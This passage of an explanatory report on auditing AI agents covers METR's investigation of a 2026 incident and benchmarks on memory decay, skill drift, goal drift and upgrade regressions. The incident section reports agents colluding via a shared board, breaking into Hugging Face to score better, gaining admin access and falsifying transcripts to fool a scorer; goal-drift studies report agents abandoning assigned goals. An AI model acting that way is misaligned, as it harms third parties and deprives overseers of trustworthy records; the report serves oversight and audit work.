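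An auditor would therefore be unwise to let a language model decide alone which step caused a failure. The much better results for DiscoveryAgent come from an easier task, in which the auditor looked for the record that contradicted a specific statement. This favours audits against precise rules, such as "an employee must approve this email", over general requests to find out what went wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also planted faults in real runs, but did not count the results as evidence. In one set, planting the faults had left a sign that let a simple rule find them all. DiscoveryAgent's test might have been too easy for the same reason, since its errors were also planted. The low score without records suggests that the altered claims did not stand out in the report, but a company's real mistakes may still be harder to find than the 25 errors planted for the test.

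### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many began to communicate through a shared message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to do better on the test.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the activity to the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it made the connection after asking Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learning that Hugging Face had already done so. Neither company could have reconstructed the whole incident from its own records.

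OpenAI had some of the evidence much earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced the activity to a hacking test and found agents using such a board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI suspended its hacking tests and made repairs, but the leaders of incident response did not understand the significance of the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Better logging would not have prevented this mistake, because staff had found the important record and misjudged it.

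Access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 was not discovered until August, at least a month later. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could have lost the evidence before it knew there was anything to investigate.

### Which agents took part

OpenAI investigated the incident with help from outside security advisers and published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR published a separate study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The study relied on a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought.

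At first, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. From these, the investigators could not tell how many agents had used the board without joining the attack. OpenAI later searched for every test transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location, and found 1,196. The investigators then traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of those had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

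To check for missing agents, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. It estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But most of the transcripts had small gaps and some ended early, so they contained only a little over 90% of that activity.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The agents had also chosen their own names, and until their third visit the investigators mistook one frequently used name for a phase of a project. An audit trail with a fixed identifier and a time for every action would have saved them much of this work.

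### What the investigators could not settle

Some agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In at least 90 of the transcripts (more than 7%), METR found that the agent had made the record show one command while it ran another. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. A hash chain would not have exposed them, because the entries were false from the start. The company would need a second record of the commands, made by software that the agents could not influence.

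METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the board and found no successful attempt, but could not rule one out. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. If an outside party had held a fingerprint of the board from 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether anyone later changed the messages already on it.

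Other questions remained open because the records ended or the investigators ran out of time. Many agents, including the most important organisers, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs but does not know why. It also did not establish what the agents would have submitted in the test, or how much they had communicated through other channels.

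Three people could not read all of the transcripts, which were very long and numbered more than a thousand, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These agents produced over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often accepted the attackers' view of events. METR noticed no deliberate deception by the agents but was not confident that it would have caught it. It says an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without them.

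### How independent the investigation was

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, interviewed nine researchers and asked for more data, which OpenAI supplied. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The two reports are not fully independent evidence, because OpenAI drew on METR's work and supplied the records METR used.

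OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official period as 26 June to 13 July, but it saw only one transcript from before 7 July. For the days in between, it had to accept OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing. The investigators also had no access to transcripts from the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, when the agents had the best opportunity to alter older records.

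OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that, while editing, it considered whether a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. Auditors with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

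METR's work was an investigation rather than a full audit, because it had no standard to apply. METR answered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, and its remit did not include OpenAI's response or planned repairs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's repairs would deal with the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

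## Measuring how agents drift

An audit finding describes an agent as it was when the auditor examined it. The email agent may follow every rule in a January audit and still behave differently by June, even though nobody meant to change it. People call this drift, but the word covers at least four processes, and a test for one can miss the others completely.

The outside world can change while the agent stays the same. If a courier company moves its tracking service to a new web address, the agent's instructions for finding a parcel no longer work. The agent's memory can decay as the agent adds notes and condenses old ones. The agent can also move away from its assigned goal, perhaps because a long series of messages pushes it towards another. A developer that hosts a model can also alter it without telling the customers whose agents use it.

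All four can happen in a live agent in the same month. To measure one, an experimenter has to let one thing change and hold the rest fixed.

| Kind of drift | What changes in the test | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside world | A service, software package or setting | The agent's model, instructions and memory |
| Memory | The length and content of the agent's history | The model, the questions and the facts they ask about |
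| Goal | Pressure from messages, or a record of earlier actions | The assigned goal, the model and the tools |
| Hosted model | Only the date | Everything the company controls, including prompts, harness, memory and tool results |

### Simulating months of conversation

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, present AgingBench, a benchmark for the decay of an agent's memory. They divide this ageing into four mechanisms:

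- Compression: the agent condenses or rewrites its notes and loses a fact.
- Interference: the fact is still in memory, but similar facts crowd it out.
- Revision: the fact has changed, and the agent answers with an old version.
- Maintenance: an operation on the memory, such as replacing the model that writes it, removes facts the agent already had.

Real conversations are a poor test because nobody has a list of the correct answers for every date. AgingBench therefore uses a program that plants facts in ordinary-looking conversations and records how they relate in a graph. In one timeline, the user gives their library membership number, 46912, in an early session and mentions an uncle's number, a cousin's number and a library book fair in later ones. The same user changes coworking spaces repeatedly but keeps the same nutritionist. The program calculates the correct answer to any question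 at any session from the graph, so Zhu and colleagues score the agent's answers by fixed rules rather than with a language model.

The main timelines have 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). The agent receives all the unchanging facts in the first eight sessions. At ten points between session 8 and session 50, the experimenters ask the same questions about these facts. They tested most combinations of model and memory system on 18 timelines, three in each of six settings, such as software planning or travel.

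After each session, the memory changes according to this rule:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ)

M(t) is the memory before session t, and H(t) is the conversation in that session. U is the memory system's procedure for updating its notes, and θ is the system's settings, including the model that writes the notes. Even if θ stays fixed, the memory keeps changing because every session supplies a new H(t). The agent cannot write to memory while it answers the test questions, so the test does not refresh its memory.

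To study maintenance, the experimenters run the same timeline twice and replace the writing model at session 30 in only one of the runs. The other run shows how many facts the memory would have lost without the change. The fact about the nutritionist is also a control. If the agent gets the coworking space wrong and the nutritionist right, the repeated revisions to the coworking space are the likely cause.

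### Finding the faulty stage

An engineer who learns only that an agent forgot something does not know what to repair, because the system may have failed to store the fact, failed to find it, or found it and misused it. Zhu and colleagues separate these faults by asking the same questions under three conditions.

Under P1, the agent works as usual. Under P2, a perfect search of the agent's own stored memory replaces its normal search. Under P3, the agent instead receives the relevant passages of the original conversations. Under P2 and P3, it also receives the competing facts, such as the uncle's library number, so it still has to choose between them.

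Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent answers 55 of 100 questions correctly under P1, 75 under P2 and 96 under P3. The errors are then:

- Retrieval: 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20
- Writing: 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21
- Use: 1 − 0.96 = 0.04

Together they add up to 0.45, the agent's total error rate under P1. A better search could recover about 20 of the 45 wrong answers, but not another 21, because the stored notes no longer contain a usable answer. Some memory systems place all their notes in the prompt and have no search step. For those, the experimenters check whether the right value is still in the notes. They count a missing value as a writing error and an overlooked one as a retrieval error.

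One real question shows why the separation is useful. The user's budget app connects to a bank called ZephyrBank, while a friend's finance tracker connects to StarlingBank. At session 50, six of seven memory systems answered "StarlingBank" when asked about the user's bank. Three of them gave the right answer under P2, so the fault was in their search. The other three were right only under P3, because they had dropped ZephyrBank or its connection to the user's app. An auditor who saw only the six identical answers might recommend the same repair for all of them.

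The measured use error is probably too low, because P3 gives agents clean passages. At session 50, agents with the memory system Mem0 misused clean passages in 2% of cases, but failed in 20% when the same passages were mixed into the material they normally saw. Zhu and colleagues say the three errors point to a likely fault but do not separate the causes exactly.

### Results for ten memory systems

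The table shows the losses by session 50 when GPT-6 Luna wrote the memory and answered the questions. Figures are shares (0.10 means 10%), and lower is better. "Interference" is the fall in accuracy on facts still in memory. "Outdated answers" is the share of revised facts for which the agent gave a version other than the current one. The last column shows the additional share of stored facts lost when GPT-4o mini took over writing the memory at session 30.

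| Memory system | How it works | Facts lost | Interference | Outdated answers | Loss after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Searches the raw text | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| HippoRAG 2 | Searches the raw text | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Self-managed | Edits a notebook kept in the prompt | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Summarize | Rewrites one summary after each session | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
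| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session and summarises the rest | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| A-Mem | Searches notes made by a model | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS | Searches notes made by a model | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| LightMem | Searches notes made by a model | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SimpleMem | Searches notes made by a model | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 | Searches notes made by a model | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

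MemoryOS lost none of the unchanging facts but gave an outdated answer for 85% of the revised ones. It keeps the old versions alongside the new one, which often does not reach the model that answers. Consolidating almost never gave outdated answers but lost 97% of the facts that never changed. A company that tested only whether its agent still had old facts would prefer MemoryOS, and might then send a parcel to a customer's previous address.

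The outdated answers come from a severe test in which each revised fact had 24 versions in 50 sessions. In separate 200-session timelines, Naive RAG gave the current version 97% of the time when a fact had six versions, 53% with 20 and 32% with 30. The danger is therefore greater for facts that change often, such as the status of a project, than for facts like a customer's address.

The choice of model matters most when the model edits its own notes. With GPT-4o mini, the self-managed notebook lost 76% of the facts instead of 9%. In one run, a single update deleted 86 notes, after which the notebook no longer contained the user's favourite cosmetics brand. By the end, the agent confidently named a brand that the user's old roommate liked. Users may not notice such errors because the wrong answer looks complete.

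Giving the model the entire history avoids much of this decay if the history is short enough. GPT-6 Luna then answered 94% of the factual questions correctly at session 50, though GPT-4o mini answered only 8%. Even GPT-6 Luna became unreliable at counting changes as their number grew. When asked how many versions of a fact there had been, it was right 92% of the time with six versions and 6% with 30. An agent that must report how often a customer changed an instruction would do better with software that counts the changes.

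### Replacing the model that maintains a memory

When GPT-4o mini took over a notebook that GPT-6 Luna had kept, the notebook lost an additional 18% of its stored facts. When GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o mini, it preserved 21 percentage points more than GPT-4o mini would have. Swapping models hardly affected the systems that search raw text or extracted notes, and Naive RAG has no writing model to replace.

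Replacing a model can be dangerous even when the new model is not weaker, as the results for Anthropic's Haiku models show. A Consolidating memory built by Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an additional 64% of its stored facts after Claude Haiku 5.5 took over. When each model maintained this kind of memory from the start, Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts and Haiku 4.5 lost 30%. The loss seems to depend on how a model rewrites notes, which cannot be inferred from its general ability.

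The loss also varied greatly between timelines. The average loss for Summarize was 24 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 50, so one company could lose nothing while another lost most of its notes.

Replacing the model leaves the existing notes untouched. Facts are lost later, as the new model rewrites the notes, so an auditor who checks the memory the day after the replacement could find every fact in place. These tests kept the same model for answering questions, whereas a planned upgrade usually changes that model too.

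AgingBench is better for comparing memory designs than for predicting how much a particular agent will forget over time. Its conversations are synthetic, and nobody has yet confirmed with data from deployed agents that the same losses build up over real weeks. Most of the models tested were small and cheap. The answers were also unusually easy to look up, because each question named the fact required. When Zhu and colleagues asked for something that depended on the fact, such as an email to the user's nutritionist, accuracy fell. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

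### Changes in the outside world

Many agents follow skills, which are written procedures for recurring jobs such as setting up a web service. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built DriftBench to test whether software can detect when an outside change has made a skill out of date. The benchmark has 174 controlled cases, which use plausible changes generated by a language model, such as a renamed setting or a new login method. Another 107 cases use real changes from software registries and release notes.

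The remaining 599 cases are controls in which the skill still works. Nothing has changed in 49 of them, and only the formatting has changed in 300. The other 250 are harder because a value in the skill has changed without affecting the procedure. For example, an outdated version number can be harmless in a comment but may break the job in an installation command.

Without these controls, a program could get a perfect score by raising an alarm about every skill. Fan and colleagues compared several methods, one of which checks every web address, version and setting it finds. It detected 30% of the harmful changes and raised false alarms in 40% of harmless cases. Their own program, SkillGuard, first identifies which values the skill depends on and checks only those. It raised no false alarms on the 599 controls and detected 76% of harmful changes with the best of five language models and 24%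 with the worst. The breakdown by type of change suggests that the 76% figure is based on 42 cases.

False alarms matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose a company has 500 skills and ten break in a month. At the rates above, the simple method would find three of the ten and raise 196 false alarms. Engineers would have to read 199 alerts to find three faults, and they would soon start ignoring the alerts.

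The same arithmetic applies to SkillGuard's results under live conditions. In a test on 49 real skills, 22 of which had drifted, it flagged 14 and was right about 12, a precision of 86%. The other two were among the 27 sound skills, a false-alarm rate of 7%. If it performed the same way for the company with 500 skills, it would give five or six correct alerts and about 36 false ones. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because reviewers later decided that both false alarms were genuine drift. Even so, precision measured on a collection where almost half the skills have drifted will not carry over to one where very few have.

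DriftBench tests the detector without running the agent. A capable agent might find that a page has moved, look for the new address and finish the job anyway. Running each skill in a full working copy of its environment would show whether this happens, but many companies do not have such a copy.

### Movement away from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested goal drift with an agent that trades shares for an imaginary investment fund. The agent might be instructed to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It then receives news articles and emails that praise funds for seeking profit or contain complaints about poor returns, but never a direct instruction to change its goal.

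The score compares this run with a baseline run in which nobody applies pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into low-emission companies in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An agent that does better under pressure scores zero.

All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the agent to ignore every other aim reduced drift considerably. In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs. Agents were more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy new ones, so measuring only purchases would have missed some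 of the drift.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so a long history alone is not enough to cause it. The agents seemed to continue the pattern of their earlier actions, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

They advised against using the test to compare future models, because the best model already did well on it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, confirmed that newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly drifted under similar pressure. They then had each model continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Other models recognised the right goal but failed to sell the unsuitable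 shares. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of the share-trading test.

A company could cause the same problem by letting a new model continue an old model's unfinished work. An auditor who tests the new model with an empty history would probably find no drift. How much drift a model inherits also depends on the task, since most of the same models recovered well in a simpler simulation of a hospital emergency room.

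Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a standing instruction, such as to save time by reusing a stored login check. Comments in the code contained arguments for doing the opposite, and each test also had a version without them. By the ninth step, GPT-5 mini was breaking the time-saving instruction in all ten runs. It hardly drifted when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Unlike the other models, Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy when comments presented full user data as more useful.

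### Silent changes in a hosted model

None of these benchmarks can detect a developer altering a hosted model. The customer sends requests to a model name, and the developer controls what runs under that name. A dated version name gives some protection, but the customer has to trust that it always refers to the same model, filters and settings.

The company can look for changes by running a fixed set of tasks on a schedule. Each run needs the same prompts, an empty or restored memory, and stored tool results instead of live ones. The model must generate new responses, since replaying saved ones would hide any change.

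One comparison is rarely enough, because a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose an agent passes 180 of 200 tasks in March and 170 in June. The drop would be good evidence of a change if repeated runs in March had all scored between 177 and 183, but it could easily be chance if they had ranged from 168 to 186. The company could also run the same tasks on a model whose weights it stores itself. If both scores fell, the likely cause would be the harness or the tests.

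### Harmful drift, useful adaptation and the baseline

A high drift score does not prove that the agent got worse. In Menon and colleagues' emergency room scenario, the agent's assigned goal is to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and it is pressured to treat the sickest first. An agent that gives in gets a bad score for doing what most doctors would want. Similarly, many of the coding agents protected passwords or personal data by breaking an instruction.

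Relying on those agents could still be dangerous. A comment attributed to a security reviewer may contain sound advice, but anyone who can edit the code could have written it. It is safer for the agent to stop and report the conflict to someone with authority to change the instruction.

In ordinary work, too, telling drift from adaptation depends on whether the agent has departed from its rules without authority. If a customer moves house and the agent starts using the new address in the customer's record, it is following the same rule as before. If it stops asking for approval to send emails because employees have always agreed, it has drifted even if every email so far was harmless, since nobody with the power to change the approval rule has done so.

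The size of the drift depends on the baseline. The earlier agent put 80% of its money into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it. If its holdings have the same proportions and the rest is in unsuitable shares, Arike and colleagues' formula, which compares the run under pressure with a baseline run, gives a drift of 0.2. This comparison is better for finding out what the pressure did. Menon and colleagues measure the distance from perfect obedience, which is 0.4 under pressure and 0.2 even without it. Their score is better for deciding whether the agent does its job.

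To decide whether an agent broke a rule, an auditor should compare its conduct with the rule in force when it acted. To find out whether the agent has changed, she should repeat the tests from the last full audit and compare the results. To find the cause of a change, she needs paired runs that differ in only one respect.

An auditor should compare each month with the last full audit, not just with the month before, and keep that baseline until somebody responsible approves a new one. If an agent skips 1% of required approvals in January and the share rises by one percentage point a month, no single monthly change looks alarming, but the share reaches 13% a year later. A stable score doesn't show compliance either, because an agent that skips 10% of approvals in both January and June has been breaking the rule all along without drifting.

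## Measuring whether an upgrade is safe

Drift is unintentional, whereas a company upgrades an agent on purpose, usually because the new version did better in tests. But a new version can have a better average score and still fail tasks that the old one could do, as long as it fixes more tasks than it breaks.

### Counting what the new version breaks

Suppose the company tests the old and new versions of its email agent on the same 100 tasks, with these invented results:

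| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The new version repairs 11 of 100 tasks and breaks six, so accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. The six are negative flips, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. If the repairs are better-worded emails and the flips are emails sent without approval, the company should keep the old version. Average accuracy is not enough to decide this, because it would also be 85% if the new version had repaired five tasks and broken none.

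The negative flip rate comes from work on image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines it as negative flips divided by all cases, which gives 6% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 6 ÷ 80 = 7.5%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) uses the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which gives 6 ÷ 15 = 40%. An auditor who reads a flip rate should check which total the company divided by.

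*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) applies the same idea to security by also counting cases in which an attack that failed on the old model succeeds on the updated one. The email agent would have such a flip if its old version ignored an instruction hidden in a customer's record and its new version followed it.

### Negative flips in language models

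*MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% for some updates and tasks, with more flips where the overall improvement was small. The highest rates may include minor declines, because in tasks such as summarisation a slightly lower score can count as a flip. The paper also describes a small add-on, trained for the new model, that reduced flips and kept most of the improvement.

Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that could identify flips while a model is in use. They studied six updates of small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In one flip, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

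No warning sign worked best everywhere. On one set of multiple-choice questions, ranking cases by the new model's confidence rated a flipped case as riskier than an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time in the five main updates, compared with 50% for guessing. But this test included only questions that the old model had answered correctly, and a company rarely knows which those are in live use. Across all the questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%. On one programming benchmark, the old model's lack of confidence predicted flips little better than chance, so the flips were not simply the hardest cases.

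Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems on a 164-problem benchmark. Sending requests back repaired some flips but also lost some of the new model's improvements. Most of these warning signs require access to a model's internal calculations, which a customer of a hosted model does not have. The company with the email agent would do better to run both versions on its own tasks and compare them case by case.

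An upgrade test should run each task several times. If an agent passes a task half the time, a single run of each version has a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of showing a negative flip, where the old version passes and the new one fails, even if the upgrade changed nothing. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts a method from clinical psychology. It divides the change on each test item by the measurement error estimated from repeated runs, and counts the change as reliable if the ratio is above 1.96.

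The company also has to decide which tasks matter most. It could list behaviors that no upgrade may break, such as waiting for approval, and refuse any version that reliably breaks one of them, whatever its average score. Even a version that passes 100 independent approval tests could still fail up to about 3% of the time.

### Four checks on a new version

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a procedure for deciding whether a new version of a skill may replace the old one. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Each skill is a separate module with its own version number, and the agent that chooses between the skills stays the same.

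A new module has to pass four checks. The interface check tests whether the rest of the system can still call the module, given its inputs, outputs and the other software it needs. The policy check tests whether the existing rules still cover everything the module can do and whether it requests wider permissions. The behaviour check compares the old and new versions on success, time, retries, rule violations, anomalies and how often they trigger recovery. The recovery check tests whether the system could still detect a failure, stop safely and return to the old version.

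Qin and colleagues give an example of a fault that ordinary tests would miss. A new grasping module succeeds more often, but it grips 40% harder and skips a check of the object's alignment. Every grasp stays below the force limit, so no rule blocks the module. But anomalies rise from 5% to 18%, and the rollback procedure relied on the skipped alignment check, so the module fails on behaviour and recovery.

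An upgrade of the email agent could fail in similar ways. A new mail tool might need an extra input the harness does not supply, or be able to send attachments, which no company rule mentions. It might ask employees to approve emails in batches of 50, which they would hardly read. Or it might store drafts in a format the old version cannot open.

### From sandbox to rollback

The checks are part of a procedure with seven stages:

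1. The system registers the new version without making it active.
2. Software applies the four checks to what it knows about the version so far.
3. The version runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, on normal tasks and on tasks with added faults.
4. In a parallel trial, it receives the same inputs as the active version but controls nothing.
5. If the results are good enough, the system activates it, sometimes with restrictions or only after human approval.
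6. A monitor watches for deterioration.
7. If the monitor finds a serious problem, the system restores the old version. It records the whole history for audit.

Qin and colleagues prepared 18 sound upgrades and 24 faulty ones. The first screening accepted all the sound ones and blocked 18 of the faulty ones. That result depends heavily on the thresholds. Loosening them by 10% cut the number of faulty upgrades blocked to nine, and tightening them by 10% raised it to all 24. The parallel trial caught 40% of the problems detected before activation, after the sandbox had missed them. Repeated retrying, for example, appeared only in the parallel trial.

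The main experiment ran for six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds, which are different starting points for the simulation. The table shows the average results in the last round. An activation counts as unsafe if the new version then behaves unsafely.

| Strategy | Task success | Unsafe activations | Runs that broke or nearly broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
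| Activate every new version at once | 72.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
| Follow the staged procedure | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The 60% figure has a standard deviation of 49 points, the value expected if nine of the 15 simulations activated an unsafe version in that round. The figure depends on when each faulty version arrived, and a separate comparison with five seeds gave 40%. The difference between 60% and zero is still statistically significant (p = 0.003).

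The benefit of upgrading under the procedure is much less certain. Success was only 1.9 points higher than with no upgrades, compared with 7.4 points higher for immediate activation, although Qin and colleagues describe the procedure as preserving most of the improvement. The 5.5-point gap between the two upgrade strategies was not statistically significant (p = 0.094), but 15 seeds were too few to measure it well, so Qin and colleagues sensibly treat it as a probable loss in success due to caution. In this experiment, never upgrading was as safe as upgrading under the procedure.

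Rollback was the weakest stage. In a separate test with five seeds, Qin and colleagues activated new versions and then added sensor noise, delays or unfamiliar object positions. The system returned to a safe working state in 79.6% of attempts. They estimate that this rate would fall to 58.3% without the recovery check before activation. They calculated the estimate from recorded runs instead of repeating the experiment, but it makes sense for a company to confirm that it can undo an upgrade before making it.

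### What a robot arm can show about software agents

Qin and colleagues planted the faults themselves and designed most of them to violate one of the four checks. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can catch the kinds of faults its designers had in mind, but not how often it would catch faults in a real software upgrade. In addition, a new robot module changes one skill at a time, while a new language model can change everything an agent does. Qin and colleagues argue that the four checks apply to whole models too, but they did not test this.

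Some stages should be easier with software. Two versions of an email agent can read the same customer's message at once, whereas two versions of a robot controller cannot both move one arm. But a parallel trial of the email agent becomes less realistic as soon as the versions respond differently. If the new version would have asked the customer a question, nobody sends it, so the company never learns how that version would have handled the answer.

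Rollback also differs, because a simulator can restore a robot's earlier position instantly. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes recovery look easier than it would be with a real robot. Similarly, reinstalling last week's version of an email agent does not recall the emails that this week's version sent. The stages before activation therefore matter more for agents whose actions are hard to undo.

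### Whether memory survives a new model

A new model may also have trouble reading the memory its predecessor wrote. AgingBench replaced the model that maintains a memory. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, studied what happens when a new model takes over an existing memory. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, on 48 synthetic histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, so the models could not know them from training.

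In the first of four tests, each model answered questions from notes that the other had written. Goyal and Ray measure what survives as

retained performance = (accuracy with inherited memory − chance) ÷ (accuracy with own memory − chance)

Random guessing would score practically zero on this test. Qwen scored 47.2% with its own notes and 33.9% with Llama's, so it retained 72% of its performance. Llama improved from 37.6% with its own notes to 47.5% with Qwen's. In an earlier trial, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 64.5%, which probably explains much of the difference. When the models instead stored facts in a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", it made almost no difference which model had written them.

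Goyal and Ray predicted that notes would lose more than five points of retained performance, averaged over both directions. The prediction failed because the gain in one direction cancelled the loss in the other. A company upgrading from Llama to Qwen would still have seen the loss, so an average can hide a bad upgrade here too.

The second test replaced the embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that software can search for similar passages. Reprocessing the whole memory with the new model raised accuracy by 11.9 points, while reprocessing only half of it raised accuracy by 5.0 points. The system gave no error message because both models produced lists of the same length, even though the numbers were not comparable.

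The third test measured whether repairing inherited notes could bring the new model to 90% of the accuracy it had with fresh notes of its own. Rewriting the notes without the original history never did. With the history, Qwen succeeded in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76, but Llama succeeded in none because it reached its output limit before finishing. A company that wants to be able to repair its agent's memory should therefore keep the original conversations where privacy rules allow, and check beforehand that the new model can process them.

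The last test showed that about 80% of the shortfall with notes came from writing them, and 81% of the shortfall with searchable transcripts came from the search. In both cases, replacing the model that reads the memory would do little to help.

The study covers only one pair of models, and Goyal and Ray designed the fixed format around the same kinds of facts that the questions tested. It therefore gives stronger support for a company testing its own migration, in the direction it plans to take, than for treating any one format as the safest.

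### Moving an agent to another model or harness

Sometimes a company replaces the model, harness and server together. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, treat an agent's identity, memory and code as the parts that must continue, and everything else as replaceable. Their migration procedure stops the old copy, saves and checks its state, loads it in the new place, and only then lets the new copy act. A valid move must meet six conditions. For example, memory must not silently reset, and only one copy may have authority to act, because otherwise two copies of the email agent could answer the same customer.

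Zhao and Zhao moved one established agent from one computer to another, from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, memory and 22 past task numbers survived. In a second study, they moved new agents from Codex to a system called Muse and back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without a move. The agent also finished its task in the one trial where the researchers killed a worker process.

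This evidence is limited. A person supervised the Muse trials, the tasks were simple arithmetic without tools, and five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true failure rate above 40%. Zhao and Zhao say their results do not show that the agent behaves the same way after a move. An auditor can use their procedure to confirm that the new system inherited the right records, but she would still have to test whether it follows the company's rules.

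### When an upgrade should trigger a new audit

An upgrade cannot change an audit finding about an agent's past behavior, but it may make the finding a less reliable guide to what the agent will do next. To judge whether it has, readers need to know which parts of the system the finding depended on, so the audit report should list those parts and their versions.

Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, and the EU requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Neither rule settles what to do about each ordinary change to an agent. The table shows one way a company and its auditor could apply the principle to the email agent.

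| Change | Effect on the earlier finding | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with the same versions and settings | None | Record it |
| New wording in the agent's instructions | Doubtful for rules the wording affects | Repeat the fixed tests and count negative flips |
| New model | Void for the agent's behaviour; may stand for staff procedures and log protection | New audit of behaviour, including inherited memory |
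| New search or note-writing system for memory | Void for what the agent remembers and retrieves | Test the existing memory; audit again if a critical case breaks |
| Wider permissions or a changed approval step | Void for every rule that relied on the old limits | New audit before use |
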